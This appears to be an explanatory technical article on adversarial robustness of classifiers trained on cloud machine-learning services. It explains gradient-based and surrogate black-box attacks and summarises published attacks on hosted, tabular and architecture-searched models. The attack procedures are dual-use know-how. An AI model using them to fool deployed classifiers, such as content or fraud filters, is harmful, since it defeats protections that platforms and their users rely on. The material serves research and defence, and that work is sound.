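# Adversarial robustness of models trained on machine-learning-as-a-service platforms

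## How training services work and what adversarial examples are

A training service is a cloud platform that trains a machine-learning model on a customer's data and usually hosts the finished model too. The industry calls this machine learning as a service (MLaaS), and the best-known providers are Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Their customers, such as a retailer with a catalogue to sort or an insurer with claims to check, have data and a task but often nobody who could build a model.

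An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually slightly, to make a model give a wrong answer. Researchers have known since 2013 that neural networks that classify ordinary photographs very accurately can misclassify altered copies that look the same to a person. Adversarial robustness is a model's ability to keep giving the right answer under such alterations. Robustness is harder to ensure on a training service because the provider makes most of the choices that affect it, and the customer often cannot see or change them.

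### From uploaded photographs to a hosted model

An online marketplace might want a model to sort sellers' product photographs into categories and keep out weapons, which it does not allow. Its staff have sorted photographs by hand for years. Some sellers may want the model to classify their knives as toys so that they can sell them.

The marketplace first uploads labelled photographs, and it alone decides which ones to include and what the labels mean. The number can be small. Microsoft's *What is Custom Vision?* suggests starting with 50 images per label for Azure Custom Vision, an image-recognition service. The provider sets the limits on format and size. Neither party asks whether the photographs resemble what a hostile seller would send, and they usually don't, because honest sellers took nearly all of them.

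The next step is choosing a model, which an automatic service largely does for the customer. Google's AutoML can handle data preparation, model selection, deployment and the tuning of hyperparameters (settings that govern training, such as how much the model changes at each step), according to Google Cloud's *Train and use your own models*. A Custom Vision customer can choose only among variants of the algorithm that suit particular subjects, such as landmarks or retail items. The marketplace would pick the retail variant but would still know little about the network it uses. If a service selects a model by comparing candidates on ordinary photographs, a candidate's resistance to altered photographs doesn't count in its favor.

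The provider trains the model with its own code on its own machines. Customers typically set a limit on time or cost. They cannot change the loss function that training minimises, so they cannot use adversarial training unless the provider offers it. Adversarial training means training a model on new adversarial examples generated against it as it learns.

The service then reports the model's accuracy. Microsoft says Custom Vision's algorithm calculates this by "testing itself on the same images" that the customer submitted, which leaves it unclear whether the service holds some of them back from training. Amazon's counterpart, Rekognition Custom Labels, can automatically split the customer's dataset to create a test set, using a function that AWS (2021) added. Either way, the test photographs come from the same source as the training photographs, so a score of 97 per cent estimates how well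 the model will do on more photographs from that source. Microsoft does warn that Custom Vision is not the best tool for subtle differences, such as minor cracks or dents in quality control, but this warning is about natural differences between objects and gives the marketplace no information about deliberate ones.

Hosting is the last step. In the image-classifier sequence in Google Cloud's *Tutorials overview*, the customer deploys the trained model to a prediction endpoint, a web address that receives inputs and returns predictions. The provider decides what a response can contain, commonly a label with a confidence score, while the customer decides who may send inputs. A marketplace, however, has to let every seller send them, at least indirectly. Custom Vision also lets the customer export the model for offline use, for instance in a phone app, but anyone able to take the app apart could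 then get a copy of the model.

No step in this sequence tests the model on a photograph deliberately altered to cause an error. Unless the marketplace runs such a test itself, a seller may well be the first to submit an altered photograph.

### Four kinds of product and which are still on sale

In fully automatic training, the customer supplies labelled data and the platform does nearly everything else. Amazon promised that its image service Custom Labels would need no machine-learning expertise (AWS, *Amazon Rekognition Custom Labels is now available in the Europe (Frankfurt)*, 2021). Fine-tuning requires a little more from the customer, who picks a large pretrained model from a catalogue and trains it further on a smaller dataset of their own. The customer knows the model's name and can adjust some settings, but had no part in the original training. Amazon added such a service to SageMaker,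 its machine-learning platform, in December 2025, covering its own Nova models and open ones such as Llama and Qwen. The two kinds of service can overlap, because an automatic image service may itself fine-tune a pretrained network without the customer seeing it.

Providers also rent out computing power on which customers run their own training code. These customers control the model and the training objective, and they face the same robustness problems as anyone else who trains a model. With a ready-made prediction service, such as Microsoft's Azure Image Analysis, the provider trains one model for everybody and doesn't use the customer's data to train it. With automatic training and fine-tuning, the problem is that customers own a model but did not make the decisions behind it.

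Some experiments attack models that customers trained on a platform, so they bear directly on the problem. Others attack providers' ready-made models, which shows what an outsider can do through an endpoint, but not to a model that a customer trained. Laboratory experiments apply the same techniques, such as fine-tuning, with software that the researchers control. The researchers can then measure everything, but it remains unclear how closely a provider's private version matches theirs.

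Providers have withdrawn many automatic products since 2024, and most of the replacements they recommend are more general. Google Cloud has replaced AutoML for text classification with prompting and tuning of Gemini, its large general-purpose model. AWS's *Amazon Fraud Detector availability change* recommends replacing that service with AutoGluon, an open-source library for automatic training that customers run themselves. Microsoft is retiring Custom Vision and points its users to the automatic training in Azure Machine Learning or to generative models. AWS's *Services in Full Shutdown* lists Lookout for Vision, Amazon's service for spotting defects in product images. Vertex AI, the platform that housed Google's remaining AutoML, has become the Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, as Cloudfresh's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform Marks the End of the Model-Centric Era* describes.

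Rekognition Custom Labels is very probably still open, although the available sources do not rule out a closure to new customers since the summer. Amazon closed two other Rekognition features to new customers on 30 April 2026 and left the rest unchanged, according to AWS's *Amazon Rekognition feature availability changes*. Custom Labels was not on the list of services closed to new customers, copied on 3 July, that accompanies Classmethod's *Here is a summary of AWS service terminations and maintenance mode transitions* (2026). AWS's manual page *Guidelines and quotas in Amazon Rekognition Custom Labels* was still online in August. The service is also absent from AWS's *Services in Sunset*, which covers announcements up to 29 September.

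| Kind | Service | Position in December 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic training | Google AutoML for images | Open | Google Cloud |
| Automatic training | Google AutoML Text | Ended 15 June 2025 | Google Cloud |
| Automatic training | Google AutoML Video | Ended 31 July 2025 | Google Cloud |
| Automatic training | Azure Machine Learning AutoML | Open | Microsoft |
| Automatic training | Azure Custom Vision | Retiring; support for existing customers until 25 September 2028 | Microsoft |
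| Automatic training | Amazon Rekognition Custom Labels | Very probably open | AWS |
| Automatic training | Amazon SageMaker Canvas (model building without code) | Outside the closures of June 2026 | Classmethod |
| Automatic training | Amazon Lookout for Vision | Ended 31 October 2025 | AWS |
| Automatic training | Amazon Fraud Detector | Closed to new customers 7 November 2025; end date 7 October 2026 | Classmethod |
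| Fine-tuning | Gemini tuning | Open | Google Cloud |
| Rented computing | SageMaker training | Open | Classmethod |
| Rented computing | Google custom training | Open | Google Cloud |
| Ready-made | Azure Image Analysis | Retiring on 25 September 2028 | Microsoft |
| Ready-made | Amazon Rekognition | Open, except streaming video and bulk image analysis for new customers | AWS |

Amazon and Google are also restricting or retiring some of their tools for inspecting models. Classmethod reports that Amazon closed SageMaker Clarify, Debugger and Model Monitor to new customers on 30 July 2026. Google will shut down Vertex Explainable AI on 16 March 2027. These tools explain predictions, trace training runs or detect data drift. The explanations gave customers some idea of which inputs a model relied on, although the tools do not search for adversarial examples.

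### Adversarial examples as an optimisation problem

To a model, a photograph is a list of numbers. A colour image 224 pixels wide and 224 high has 150,528 of them, one for each of three colours at each pixel, and it is usual to scale them to lie between 0 and 1. Write x for the photograph, y for its correct label and δ for the change an attacker makes. Write L(x, y) for the model's loss, the number that training pushes down and that grows as the model assigns less probability to the label y. The attacker looks for the change that raises the loss most while staying small:

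maximise L(x + δ, y) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε and 0 ≤ x + δ ≤ 1

The attack succeeds if the model's label for x + δ differs from y. The symbol ‖δ‖∞ is the max norm, the largest change to any single number in the list, and ε is the perturbation budget. With ε = 8/255, a common choice in research on colour images, no colour value may change by more than 8 steps on the usual scale of 0 to 255, but all 150,528 values may change at once. Other norms need different budgets. Under the Euclidean norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, the same attack could have a size of about 12.2. A robustness figure therefore means little without both the norm and the value of ε.

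The perturbation budget is a proxy for the requirement that the correct answer stay the same, since a knife with slightly different pixels is still a knife. Real sellers don't have to stay within that budget. They can crop the picture, change the background or lay a toy beside the knife, as long as buyers still recognise what is for sale. A model that resists changes within a small budget has therefore passed a precise test, but one that covers only part of what an attacker might do.

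An untargeted attack succeeds if the model outputs any wrong label. In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses a label t and minimizes L(x + δ, t) instead. A seller who wants the knife classified as a toy has a harder task than one who only needs to avoid the label "weapon", because the model must output one particular label out of many.

Attackers who can compute gradients have two standard methods. The gradient of the loss with respect to the photograph, ∇ₓL, records for every number in x how fast the loss would change if that number rose slightly. The fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy published in 2014, takes one step:

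x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

The attacker moves every number in the photograph by the full ε, up where the gradient is positive and down where it is negative, then clips any value that falls outside the range from 0 to 1. If the loss were a linear function of the photograph, this would raise it by ε times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries, and no other change within the budget could raise it more. This sum explains much of why image models are vulnerable, since a hundred thousand negligible effects that all raise the loss can add up to a large one.

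Real losses curve, and a single long step can overshoot. Projected gradient descent takes many short steps of size α and recomputes the gradient after each:

xₖ₊₁ = Π(xₖ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₖ, y)))

Here Π is the projection, which moves any number more than ε from its original value back to the edge of the budget and keeps every number between 0 and 1. Attackers often run the attack several times, each from a random point within the budget, because different starting points can lead to different results. For a targeted attack, both methods use t in place of y and subtract the step instead of adding it.

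### What the attacker knows

Both formulas need the gradient, and computing it requires the model's internal parameters. An attacker with white-box access knows the whole model, including these parameters. An attacker with black-box access can only send inputs and read outputs. Grey-box access is between the two, and means the attacker knows part of how the model was made, for example which public pretrained network the provider started from.

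On a training service, these levels of access do not depend on who owns the model. A marketplace that can only query its model through an endpoint has black-box access and cannot run either gradient attack on it directly. If the marketplace exports the model into an app, a seller who extracts the file may have white-box access.

Black-box attackers can send many slightly different inputs to estimate how the output changes, or they can rely on transfer. An adversarial example transfers if it fools a model other than the one it was made on. The attacker trains or downloads a surrogate model, uses its gradients to make an adversarial example, and sends that to the target. Researchers used this method in 2016 to fool models they had trained on Amazon's and Google's services. Transfer is never certain, but it tends to work better the more the surrogate resembles the target, so grey-box knowledge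 is valuable.

### Attack success rate, robust accuracy and test accuracy

Experimenters report two measures that are easily confused, attack success rate and robust accuracy. The attack success rate is the share of attempted adversarial examples that achieve the attacker's stated goal. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly when an attack may alter each one within the budget. Suppose a model correctly classifies 95 per cent of unaltered photographs, and an untargeted attack succeeds on 80 per cent of those it classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is then 0.95 × 0.20, or 19 per cent. Robust accuracy cannot be calculated this way from the success rate of a targeted attack, because an attempt that fails to produce the attacker's chosen label may still produce another wrong one.

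Strictly, robust accuracy is a model's accuracy under the worst changes the budget allows, but an experiment can only test the changes its attack finds. The measured value is therefore an upper limit on the true robust accuracy, and a weak attack makes a model look more robust than it is.

Accuracy on ordinary test data does not guarantee any useful level of robustness to adversarial examples, as an invented example shows. Suppose a model distinguishes photographs of mugs from photographs of bowls, and each photograph has 10,001 values between 0 and 1. One value comes from a patch in the corner where the studio places a coded card. It averages 0.75 for mugs and 0.25 for bowls, with a standard deviation of 0.05. Each of the other 10,000 values averages 0.505 for mugs and 0.495 for bowls, with a standard deviation of 0.1. All the values vary independently.

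Model A uses only the 10,000 faint values, adding them up and outputting "mug" if the total exceeds 5,000. The total averages 5,050 for mugs and 4,950 for bowls, with a standard deviation of 10 in each class, so the typical photograph is five standard deviations on the correct side of the threshold. Model B uses only the card, outputs "mug" if the card's value exceeds 0.5, and has the same margin of five standard deviations. Each model errs about three times in ten million, so an accuracy report would show 100 per cent for both.

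Suppose an attacker can change each value in a photograph by at most 0.01 (a max-norm budget of ε = 0.01), about two and a half steps on the scale of 0 to 255. The attacker darkens every value in a mug photograph by 0.01, as the fast gradient sign method would. Model A's total falls by 100, to an average of 4,950, and it classifies almost every mug as a bowl. Brightening the bowl photographs by the same amount makes it classify almost all of them as mugs. Model B's card value drops from 0.75 to 0.74, which is still 4.8 standard deviations on the correct side of the threshold. Robust accuracy is practically zero for A and practically 100 per cent for B.

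The marketplace would not have exposed the difference by testing on thousands of photographs with random noise added, either. If each value moves up or down by 0.01 at random, the changes mostly cancel, and model A's total typically shifts by about 1. It would have to shift by 50 to change the answer.

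## Default model types: linear models and tree ensembles

Model A, which added up 10,000 faint values in the mug example, was a linear model. In 2016 Amazon's service trained linear models by default, and three researchers showed how easily an outsider could fool one. For tables of data, today's services mostly train ensembles of decision trees, which attackers can also fool, but with different methods.

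### The 2016 attacks on Amazon's and Google's services

Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, trained models on Amazon Machine Learning and Google's Cloud Prediction API, then attacked them. They uploaded the training images from MNIST, a standard research collection of handwritten digits stored as 28-by-28-pixel greyscale images. Neither service offered a choice of learning algorithm. On Amazon's service they could change the data transformations, limit the model's size and the number of passes over the data, turn off shuffling, and change or remove regularisation (a penalty on large weights), but they kept the defaults. On Google's service they could specify only that the task had several classes and which column held the labels. Amazon's model classified 92.17 per cent of the test images correctly, and Google's 92 per cent.

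As attackers, they used only the labels that came back from the two endpoints and ignored any confidence scores. They had no access to gradients, so they trained a surrogate, starting with 100 images from the test set:

1. Send the images to the service and record the label it returns for each.
2. Train the surrogate on these images and labels. The researchers tried a neural network and a logistic regression.
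3. Make an altered copy of each image by moving every pixel a fixed distance λ, up or down according to the sign of the surrogate's gradient for that label.
4. Add the copies to the set, which doubles it, and repeat.

The attacker shifts each copy in a direction that quickly changes the surrogate's output, so the copies' labels help locate the boundaries between the target's classes. The attacker has sent 100·2³ = 800 queries after three doublings and 6,400 after six. To save queries, the researchers tried copying only 400 randomly chosen images in each round after the third, which brings the total for six rounds to 800 + 400·3 = 2,000. In this version they also reversed the direction of the step every few rounds, because that had made surrogates match their targets better in laboratory trials.

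They then applied the fast gradient sign method to the surrogate with ε = 0.3, made an adversarial example from each of the 10,000 test images, and sent them all to the target. These are the shares that the two hosted models misclassified:

| Queries | Surrogate | Amazon's model | Google's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | Neural network | 87.44% | 84.50% |
| 800 | Logistic regression | 96.19% | 88.94% |
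| 6,400 | Neural network | 96.78% | 97.17% |
| 6,400 | Logistic regression | 96.43% | 92.05% |
| 2,000, with sampling | Neural network | 95.68% | 91.57% |
| 2,000, with sampling | Logistic regression | 95.83% | 97.72% |

After searching Amazon's documentation, the researchers found a page stating that the service trained a multinomial logistic regression, a linear model for several classes. The surrogate was also a logistic regression, which would explain why it did so well after only 800 queries. The researchers never learned what type of model Google used. An ordinary customer of either service would have had no more information than they did, and little reason to look for it.

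Deep networks were vulnerable to the same procedure. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, had already tried it on MetaMind, a service that trained deep neural networks automatically. MetaMind took 36 hours to train a digit classifier, which reached 94.97 per cent accuracy. Using a surrogate built from 150 test images, the researchers fooled the classifier with 84.24 per cent of their adversarial examples at ε = 0.3. With a second surrogate, built from 100 digits they drew on a laptop trackpad, they succeeded with 78.72 per cent. The second surrogate classified only 67 per cent of test digits correctly, so a surrogate can be a poor classifier and still produce effective adversarial examples. In both projects the researchers attacked only models on their own accounts, and they reported the attacks to all three companies.

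### Why small changes move a linear score so far

A linear model multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results. For a choice between two digits, say 3 and 8, the score is s(x) = w·x + b, where w is the list of weights and b is a constant. The model answers "3" if the score is positive. If an attacker adds a change δ, the score moves by w·δ, and the budget limits how far:

w·δ = Σ wᵢδᵢ ≤ Σ |wᵢ||δᵢ| ≤ ε Σ |wᵢ| = ε‖w‖₁

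Here ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the weights' absolute values. The fast gradient sign method raises or lowers the score by this full amount, because the gradient of a linear score is w. As Papernot and colleagues point out, the method finds the most damaging change for logistic regression but only approximates it for a deep network.

Suppose a logistic regression model that distinguishes 3s from 8s gives the 784 pixels of a digit an average absolute weight of 0.02. Then ‖w‖₁ is 15.68, and an attacker with a budget of ε = 0.1 can shift the score by 1.57. A digit classified as a 3 with 80 per cent probability has a score of 1.39. The shift lowers the score to −0.18, which reduces the probability to about 45 per cent and changes the answer to 8. With ε = 0.3 the shift is 4.7, enough to change any answer given with less than 99 per cent confidence. The shift on a real digit is somewhat smaller because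 pixels that are already fully black or white can move in only one direction.

The formula also shows why a rough surrogate is enough. The attacker needs only the signs of the weights, not their sizes. If the surrogate has the right sign for pixels that carry 80 per cent of the total weight, those pixels push the score in the intended direction and the others push it back. The net shift is 60 per cent of the maximum, or 2.8 at ε = 0.3, which is enough to overturn an answer given with 94 per cent confidence.

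Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow measured how often adversarial examples transfer between models in the laboratory, again on MNIST. When they trained five logistic regressions on separate sets of 10,000 images, each misclassified more than 94 per cent of the examples made on any other. The figure for deep networks was at least 49 per cent. Transfer between different types of model varied widely. A decision tree misclassified 87.42 per cent of the examples made on a logistic regression, while a deep network misclassified at most 38.27 per cent of the examples made on any other type. A majority vote of five different models was wrong on up to 44.14 per cent of examples, so combining several types gave only partial protection.

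### A failed repair and the limits of the experiment

Customers of Google's service could change the training data but not the training method, so Papernot and colleagues added their adversarial examples to the training set and had the service train a new model. The new model's accuracy on ordinary images was 91.25 per cent, slightly lower than before. They then trained a new neural-network surrogate for it. Adversarial examples made with this surrogate fooled the retrained model 94.2 per cent of the time after three rounds and 100 per cent after six.

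The retrained model was trained on examples made to fool its predecessor, but the attacker could make new ones to fool the retrained model. Proper adversarial training generates new examples at every step, and Papernot and colleagues noted that Google's interface did not support this. The type of model may also have been a problem. A linear model can resist the sign attack only if the gap between its classes is large compared with ε‖w‖₁, and extra training data may not be able to create that gap. The researchers suspected that Google also used a simple model of this kind, but they could not check.

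The percentages need careful interpretation because digits are an easy task and ε = 0.3 is nearly ten times the 8/255 budget common for colour photographs, although people can still read the altered digits. The two models also misclassified about 8 per cent of the images before any attack, and the misclassification rates may include those images. Even if they all stayed misclassified, the attack with 800 queries and a logistic-regression surrogate succeeded on at least 95.8 per cent of the images that Amazon's model had classified correctly, and at least 87.9 per cent for Google's.

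Both companies have since replaced these services. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018) reports that the Prediction API became the Cloud Machine Learning Engine, and distinguishes that platform from Google's ready-made Cloud Vision service, the target of later attacks. The 2016 experiment is still valuable because it is one of the few that targeted models a customer had trained on a platform with default settings.

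### What services now train on tables of data

The successors of those services automate the most when the data is a table, such as a lender's past applications or an insurer's claims. AWS's *Training modes and algorithm support* explains that Amazon's SageMaker Autopilot can choose its method based on the size of the dataset. For datasets under 100 megabytes, it trains several models and stacks them into an ensemble. The candidates are three versions of boosted trees (LightGBM, CatBoost and XGBoost), two kinds of randomised forest, linear models and two neural networks. For larger datasets, it runs up to 100 trials with a linear model, XGBoost or a neural network and keeps the best, so a customer can end up with a purely linear model.

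Google's AutoML tries neural networks and boosted trees. It cross-validates roughly ten of the best candidates and combines them into one final model, according to Google Cloud's *Tabular Workflow for End-to-End AutoML*. Even evaluation on ordinary test data is optional in that workflow. Microsoft's *Run an Automated Machine Learning experiment* lists more algorithms for the Azure service, including logistic regression, random forests, LightGBM and XGBoost. Customers can block individual algorithms.

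Most of these candidates are built from decision trees. A tree puts each record through a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether the applicant's income exceeds 40,000, and gives the same score to all records with the same test results. A random forest averages many trees. Boosting adds up many small trees, each trained to correct the errors of those before it. The score therefore changes in steps, so raising an income from 38,000 to 39,000 may have no effect, while raising it from 39,990 to 40,010 may change the prediction.

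These steps defeat attacks that rely on gradients, which can make a tree ensemble look much safer than it is. In *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, Rajhans and Khawarev (2026) trained random forests and XGBoost models on four security datasets and attacked them with changes of up to 0.3 standard deviations per column. They scored each model by its average accuracy as the allowed change grew from zero to that limit. XGBoost scored 0.89 to 1.00 on the four datasets against an attack that estimates gradients by nudging one column at a time, but 0.30 to 0.46 against Square Attack, which tries random changes and keeps those that help. On the dataset of phishing web addresses, the gradient attack got no stronger with ten times as many iterations, because a nudge that crosses no threshold gives no information about where the thresholds are.

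Random forests did better than XGBoost against Square Attack on the phishing data (0.79 vs. 0.36) but worse on one set of network traffic (0.18 vs. 0.30). Each figure comes from a single run on 300 records, so small differences mean little.

Rajhans and Khawarev also tried the fix that had failed on Google's service: they added Square Attack examples equal to a quarter of the training set and retrained. On the phishing data, XGBoost's score rose from 0.37 to 0.76 with almost no loss of ordinary accuracy, while the random forest's fell slightly, from 0.77 to 0.72. The gains on network traffic were smaller. A customer could do the same on any service that accepts uploaded data, but would have to attack the new model to learn whether it helped.

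### Altered records must stay realistic

Attacks on tables can also make a model look worse than it is. Rajhans and Khawarev let every column change independently, and they acknowledge that this can produce impossible records. For example, a record could show a network connection carrying more bytes than its packets can hold. A small budget for changes to an image more or less ensures that it still looks the same to a person. Tables have no such measure of similarity, and *Crafting Imperceptible On-Manifold Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* (2025) warns that attacks built around image-style budgets often produce records that stand out from real data. A fair test therefore allows only records that could exist and changes that the attacker could really make.

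Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026), in *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models*, showed how much this rule matters. They trained a CatBoost model on four columns of data to sort network traffic into normal connections and several kinds of attack. It classified 99.3 per cent of 1,000 test records correctly. HopSkipJump, an attack designed for images, changed the model's answer for 81.8 per cent of them, but it had put values as high as 247,739 into fields that allow only 0 and 1. Once the researchers discounted such records, the rate was 0.12 per cent.

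An attack designed for tables kept each category valid and changed numbers by at most 20 per cent. It reduced the model's accuracy from 99.3 to 11.3 per cent in less than a fifth of a second. When the researchers used it only to pass hostile traffic off as normal, it succeeded for 84.53 per cent of the 737 hostile records. They also rated the model's robustness from 0 to 100, using the most effective attack for each goal. The rating was 73 with the image-style attacks, after the discount, and 13 with attacks suited to tables. A customer who ran only the image-style attacks could wrongly conclude that the model was robust.

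Even this test may overestimate the attacker's success, because Silva and colleagues checked the format of each field but not the relationships between fields. Changing a connection's protocol, for example, may stop the intrusion from working.

### Boosted trees and pretrained tabular models compared

Newer models such as TabPFN and TabICL need no training on the customer's data. They are large neural networks that their developers have already trained on synthetic tables. The user supplies up to several thousand labelled records along with each new record, and the model infers the pattern from them. AWS and Google Cloud do not list TabPFN or TabICL among the algorithms for their automatic services, but their accuracy is competitive with that of boosted trees.

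*On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues, 2025) compared tabular foundation models with older model types on credit applications, web addresses and intensive-care patient records. Each dataset had between 9 and 31 rules about which records are possible, and the attack had to follow them. The attack used gradients where the model had them and then an evolutionary search, which also works on trees. The table shows the percentage of records in the class of interest that each model classified correctly, before and after the attack. This measure is narrower than robust accuracy, which covers every class.

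| Model | Credit | Web addresses | Intensive care |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 67.9 → 10.3 | 97.4 → 16.3 | 80.4 → 35.7 |
| Random forest | 64.6 → 27.5 | 95.9 → 48.3 | 49.3 → 11.0 |
| TabPFN (version 2) | 59.7 → 9.0 | 97.1 → 25.2 | 70.7 → 30.8 |
| TabICL | 59.6 → 10.2 | 96.7 → 20.2 | 75.5 → 30.5 |
| TabNet (neural network) | 67.5 → 0.3 | 93.4 → 9.1 | 79.7 → 5.5 |
| STG (neural network) | 66.0 → 52.6 | 93.3 → 56.9 | 77.6 → 63.6 |

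The attacker here had full access to the model and a large budget, so these results are close to worst cases. But an attacker with less access could do nearly as well on some data. On the credit applications, examples made on another neural network, VIME, reduced XGBoost's score to 10.2 per cent, as low as the direct attack did. Examples made on a random forest reduced it to 42.1 per cent. Attacks on TabPFN depended heavily on how many of the supplied records the attacker knew. An attacker who knew all of them could reduce its score on the credit data to 9.2 per cent, but with only a tenth of them the score averaged 46.0 per cent. Changing those records can also help defend the model. When Djilani and colleagues replaced some of them with adversarial versions, TabPFN's score under direct attack rose from 9.0 to 41.2 per cent.

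*A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) reports more favourable results for TabPFN. Across 49 datasets, TabPFN averaged 0.854 on clean data, against 0.828 for XGBoost, and it stayed ahead under all eight manipulations tested, although one of the gaps was too small to be sure of. Several of these manipulations corrupt the training data or rescale whole columns, so the results are little evidence of how either model would handle an applicant who alters a single application to get a loan.

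On the credit data, XGBoost's ordinary score is less than two points higher than STG's, and a service that ranks candidates by such scores would pick XGBoost. Under attack, however, STG scores 42 points higher. Neural networks like STG are not safer in general, since TabNet scored below 10 per cent under attack in the laboratory on all three datasets. Google Cloud offers a separate TabNet workflow and recommends it because users can see which columns the model relied on.

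None of these studies attacked a finished ensemble from Autopilot or Google's AutoML, so the robustness of those ensembles is unknown. A customer on Azure could block XGBoost and keep random forests, which were more robust on credit applications and web addresses. On the intensive-care records, however, random forests performed worse than XGBoost both before and after the attack.

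## Automated architecture search

Architecture search automates the design of a neural network for a given dataset, choosing how many layers it has, what each layer computes and how the layers connect. In laboratory tests on image classifiers, the resulting networks were often easier to fool than networks that people designed, although they tended to be slightly more accurate on ordinary images. Those tests all used academic search methods. Providers rarely disclose the methods they use, and a customer often cannot tell whether a service ran a search at all.

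### How DARTS designs a network

Early searches had to evaluate many candidate networks, and one that used evolution took the equivalent of 3,150 days on a single graphics processor (GPU). *DARTS* (Liu, Simonyan and Yang, 2018) reduced the search time to a few GPU days, and many later methods build on it.

DARTS (Differentiable Architecture Search) designs a small building block, called a cell, and stacks copies of it to make the network. A cell is a graph whose nodes hold feature maps, which are grids of numbers that record where a pattern appears in the image. Each edge applies an operation to one node's maps and passes the result to a later node. Each edge has eight candidate operations: four kinds of convolution (sliding a small filter across the maps), two kinds of pooling (taking the maximum or average of neighbouring values), a skip connection, which passes the maps on unchanged, and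 "zero", which means no connection. A cell has two input nodes, four intermediate nodes and an output node. Each intermediate node can receive an edge from every node before it, so there are 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 14 edges and more than four trillion (8¹⁴) ways to assign the operations.

Instead of trying these one at a time, DARTS runs all eight operations on every edge and takes a weighted average of the results. Each operation o has an adjustable number aₒ, and the softmax function turns these numbers into weights that add up to 1:

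weight of o = exp(aₒ) / Σ exp(aₒ′)

For example, three operations with values of 2, 1 and 0 would get weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Because the weights change smoothly, gradient descent can adjust the architecture the same way it adjusts a network's filters.

The search must find good values for both the architecture numbers a and the network's ordinary parameters w. Write T for the loss on training images and V for the loss on a separate set of validation images. The problem has two levels:

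minimise V(w*(a), a) over a, where w*(a) is the w that minimises T(w, a)

Solving it exactly would mean training a network to completion before every small change to a. DARTS takes one training step instead, w′ = w − ξ∇T(w, a), where ξ is the step size and the gradient is with respect to w. It then uses w′ in place of the fully trained parameters and repeats two moves:

1. Change a slightly to reduce V(w′, a).
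2. Change w slightly to reduce T(w, a).

When the search ends, DARTS keeps the two strongest connections into each intermediate node, ignoring "zero". Liu and colleagues ran the search four times, chose the cell that did best after a short training run, then trained the final network from scratch. It misclassified 2.76 per cent of the test images in CIFAR-10, a dataset of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes.

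A small example from Liu and colleagues shows that the single step can change which architecture the search selects. Let V = aw − 2a + 1 and T = (w − a)². Full training gives w = a, so V becomes (a − 1)² and the best architecture is a = 1. With the single step, the search settles at a = 2/(1 + 2ξ), which equals 1 only when ξ = 0.5. It settles at 1.67 when ξ = 0.1, and at 2 when ξ = 0, which corresponds to a faster version of DARTS that leaves out the training step.

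### Attacks on searched and hand-designed networks

Pang, Xi and colleagues (*On the Security Risks of AutoML*, 2021) compared networks from ten search methods, including DARTS and a method that picks cells at random, with seven hand-designed networks, such as ResNet, DenseNet and VGG. They trained them all the same way on CIFAR-10, on CIFAR-100 (similar photographs in 100 classes) and on a reduced, 60-class version of ImageNet. On CIFAR-10 the searched networks classified 96.7 to 97.2 per cent of ordinary test images correctly, and the hand-designed ones 95.1 to 96.8 per cent.

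The researchers then ran targeted projected gradient descent on 1,000 test images from each dataset, with ε = 8/255, steps of 2/255 and five random starts. The easiest target was the class the network ranked second, and the attack had three steps to reach it. The hardest was the class ranked last, with seven steps. On CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded against the searched networks more than 90 per cent of the time for the easiest target and more than 75 per cent for the hardest. Hand-designed networks generally resisted the attack better on all three datasets. The gap also appeared when the attacker could only query the network and estimate gradients from its outputs. The gap narrowed as the budget grew, because untargeted attacks eventually succeeded almost every time against both groups.

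The searched networks also tended to fail on the same images. With ε = 4/255 and the hardest target, more than 300 of the 1,000 images could be turned into adversarial examples for seven of the ten searched networks, compared with fewer than ten images for all seven hand-designed networks. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference because it includes every hand-designed network but allows for three exceptions among the searched ones. It also does not measure transfer, since the attack altered each image separately for each network.

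Devaguptapu, Agarwal and colleagues (2020), in *On Adversarial Robustness*, had found a similar gap, but only against stronger attacks. The table shows some of their results on CIFAR-10 as percentages of test images classified correctly. None of the networks had adversarial training, and the perturbation budget was again 8/255.

| Network | Origin | No attack | One-step attack | Ten-step attack |
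|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Hand-designed | 93.5 | 52.4 | 24.3 |
| DenseNet-169 | Hand-designed | 94.7 | 53.5 | 26.2 |
| VGG-16 | Hand-designed | 94.1 | 52.4 | 20.0 |
| DARTS | Searched | 97.0 | 58.5 | 7.1 |
| NSGA-Net | Searched | 96.9 | 66.1 | 11.1 |
| ProxylessNAS | Searched | 97.9 | 51.7 | 3.2 |

A customer who tested only with the fast gradient sign method would have concluded that most of the networks found by automated search were more robust.

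The comparison is less controlled than that of Pang and colleagues, because Devaguptapu and colleagues often used networks that other researchers had already trained in different ways. Size may also matter, since the DARTS network has only 3.35 million parameters, and larger networks were generally more robust in four of the five families that they compared on ImageNet. The ImageNet results are also mixed. An answer counted as correct if the right class was among the network's top five. Under the ten-step attack, DenseNet-169 scored 10.5 per cent, but ProxylessNAS (6.5) beat ResNet-50 (4.7) and VGG-16 (1.6). The best score, 17.0 per cent, came from an EfficientNet, which its designers had scaled up from a searched network.

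### Fast early learning as an explanation

Pang and colleagues trace the weakness to shortcuts such as DARTS's single training step. A search that judges candidates long before they finish training tends to select those that learn quickly at the start. These usually have wide, shallow cells, where many intermediate nodes connect directly to the inputs. They also have many skip connections, which help gradients travel back through the network. In the nine searched cells the researchers examined, the longest path from input to output averaged 2.8 connections, and five had at least two skip connections.

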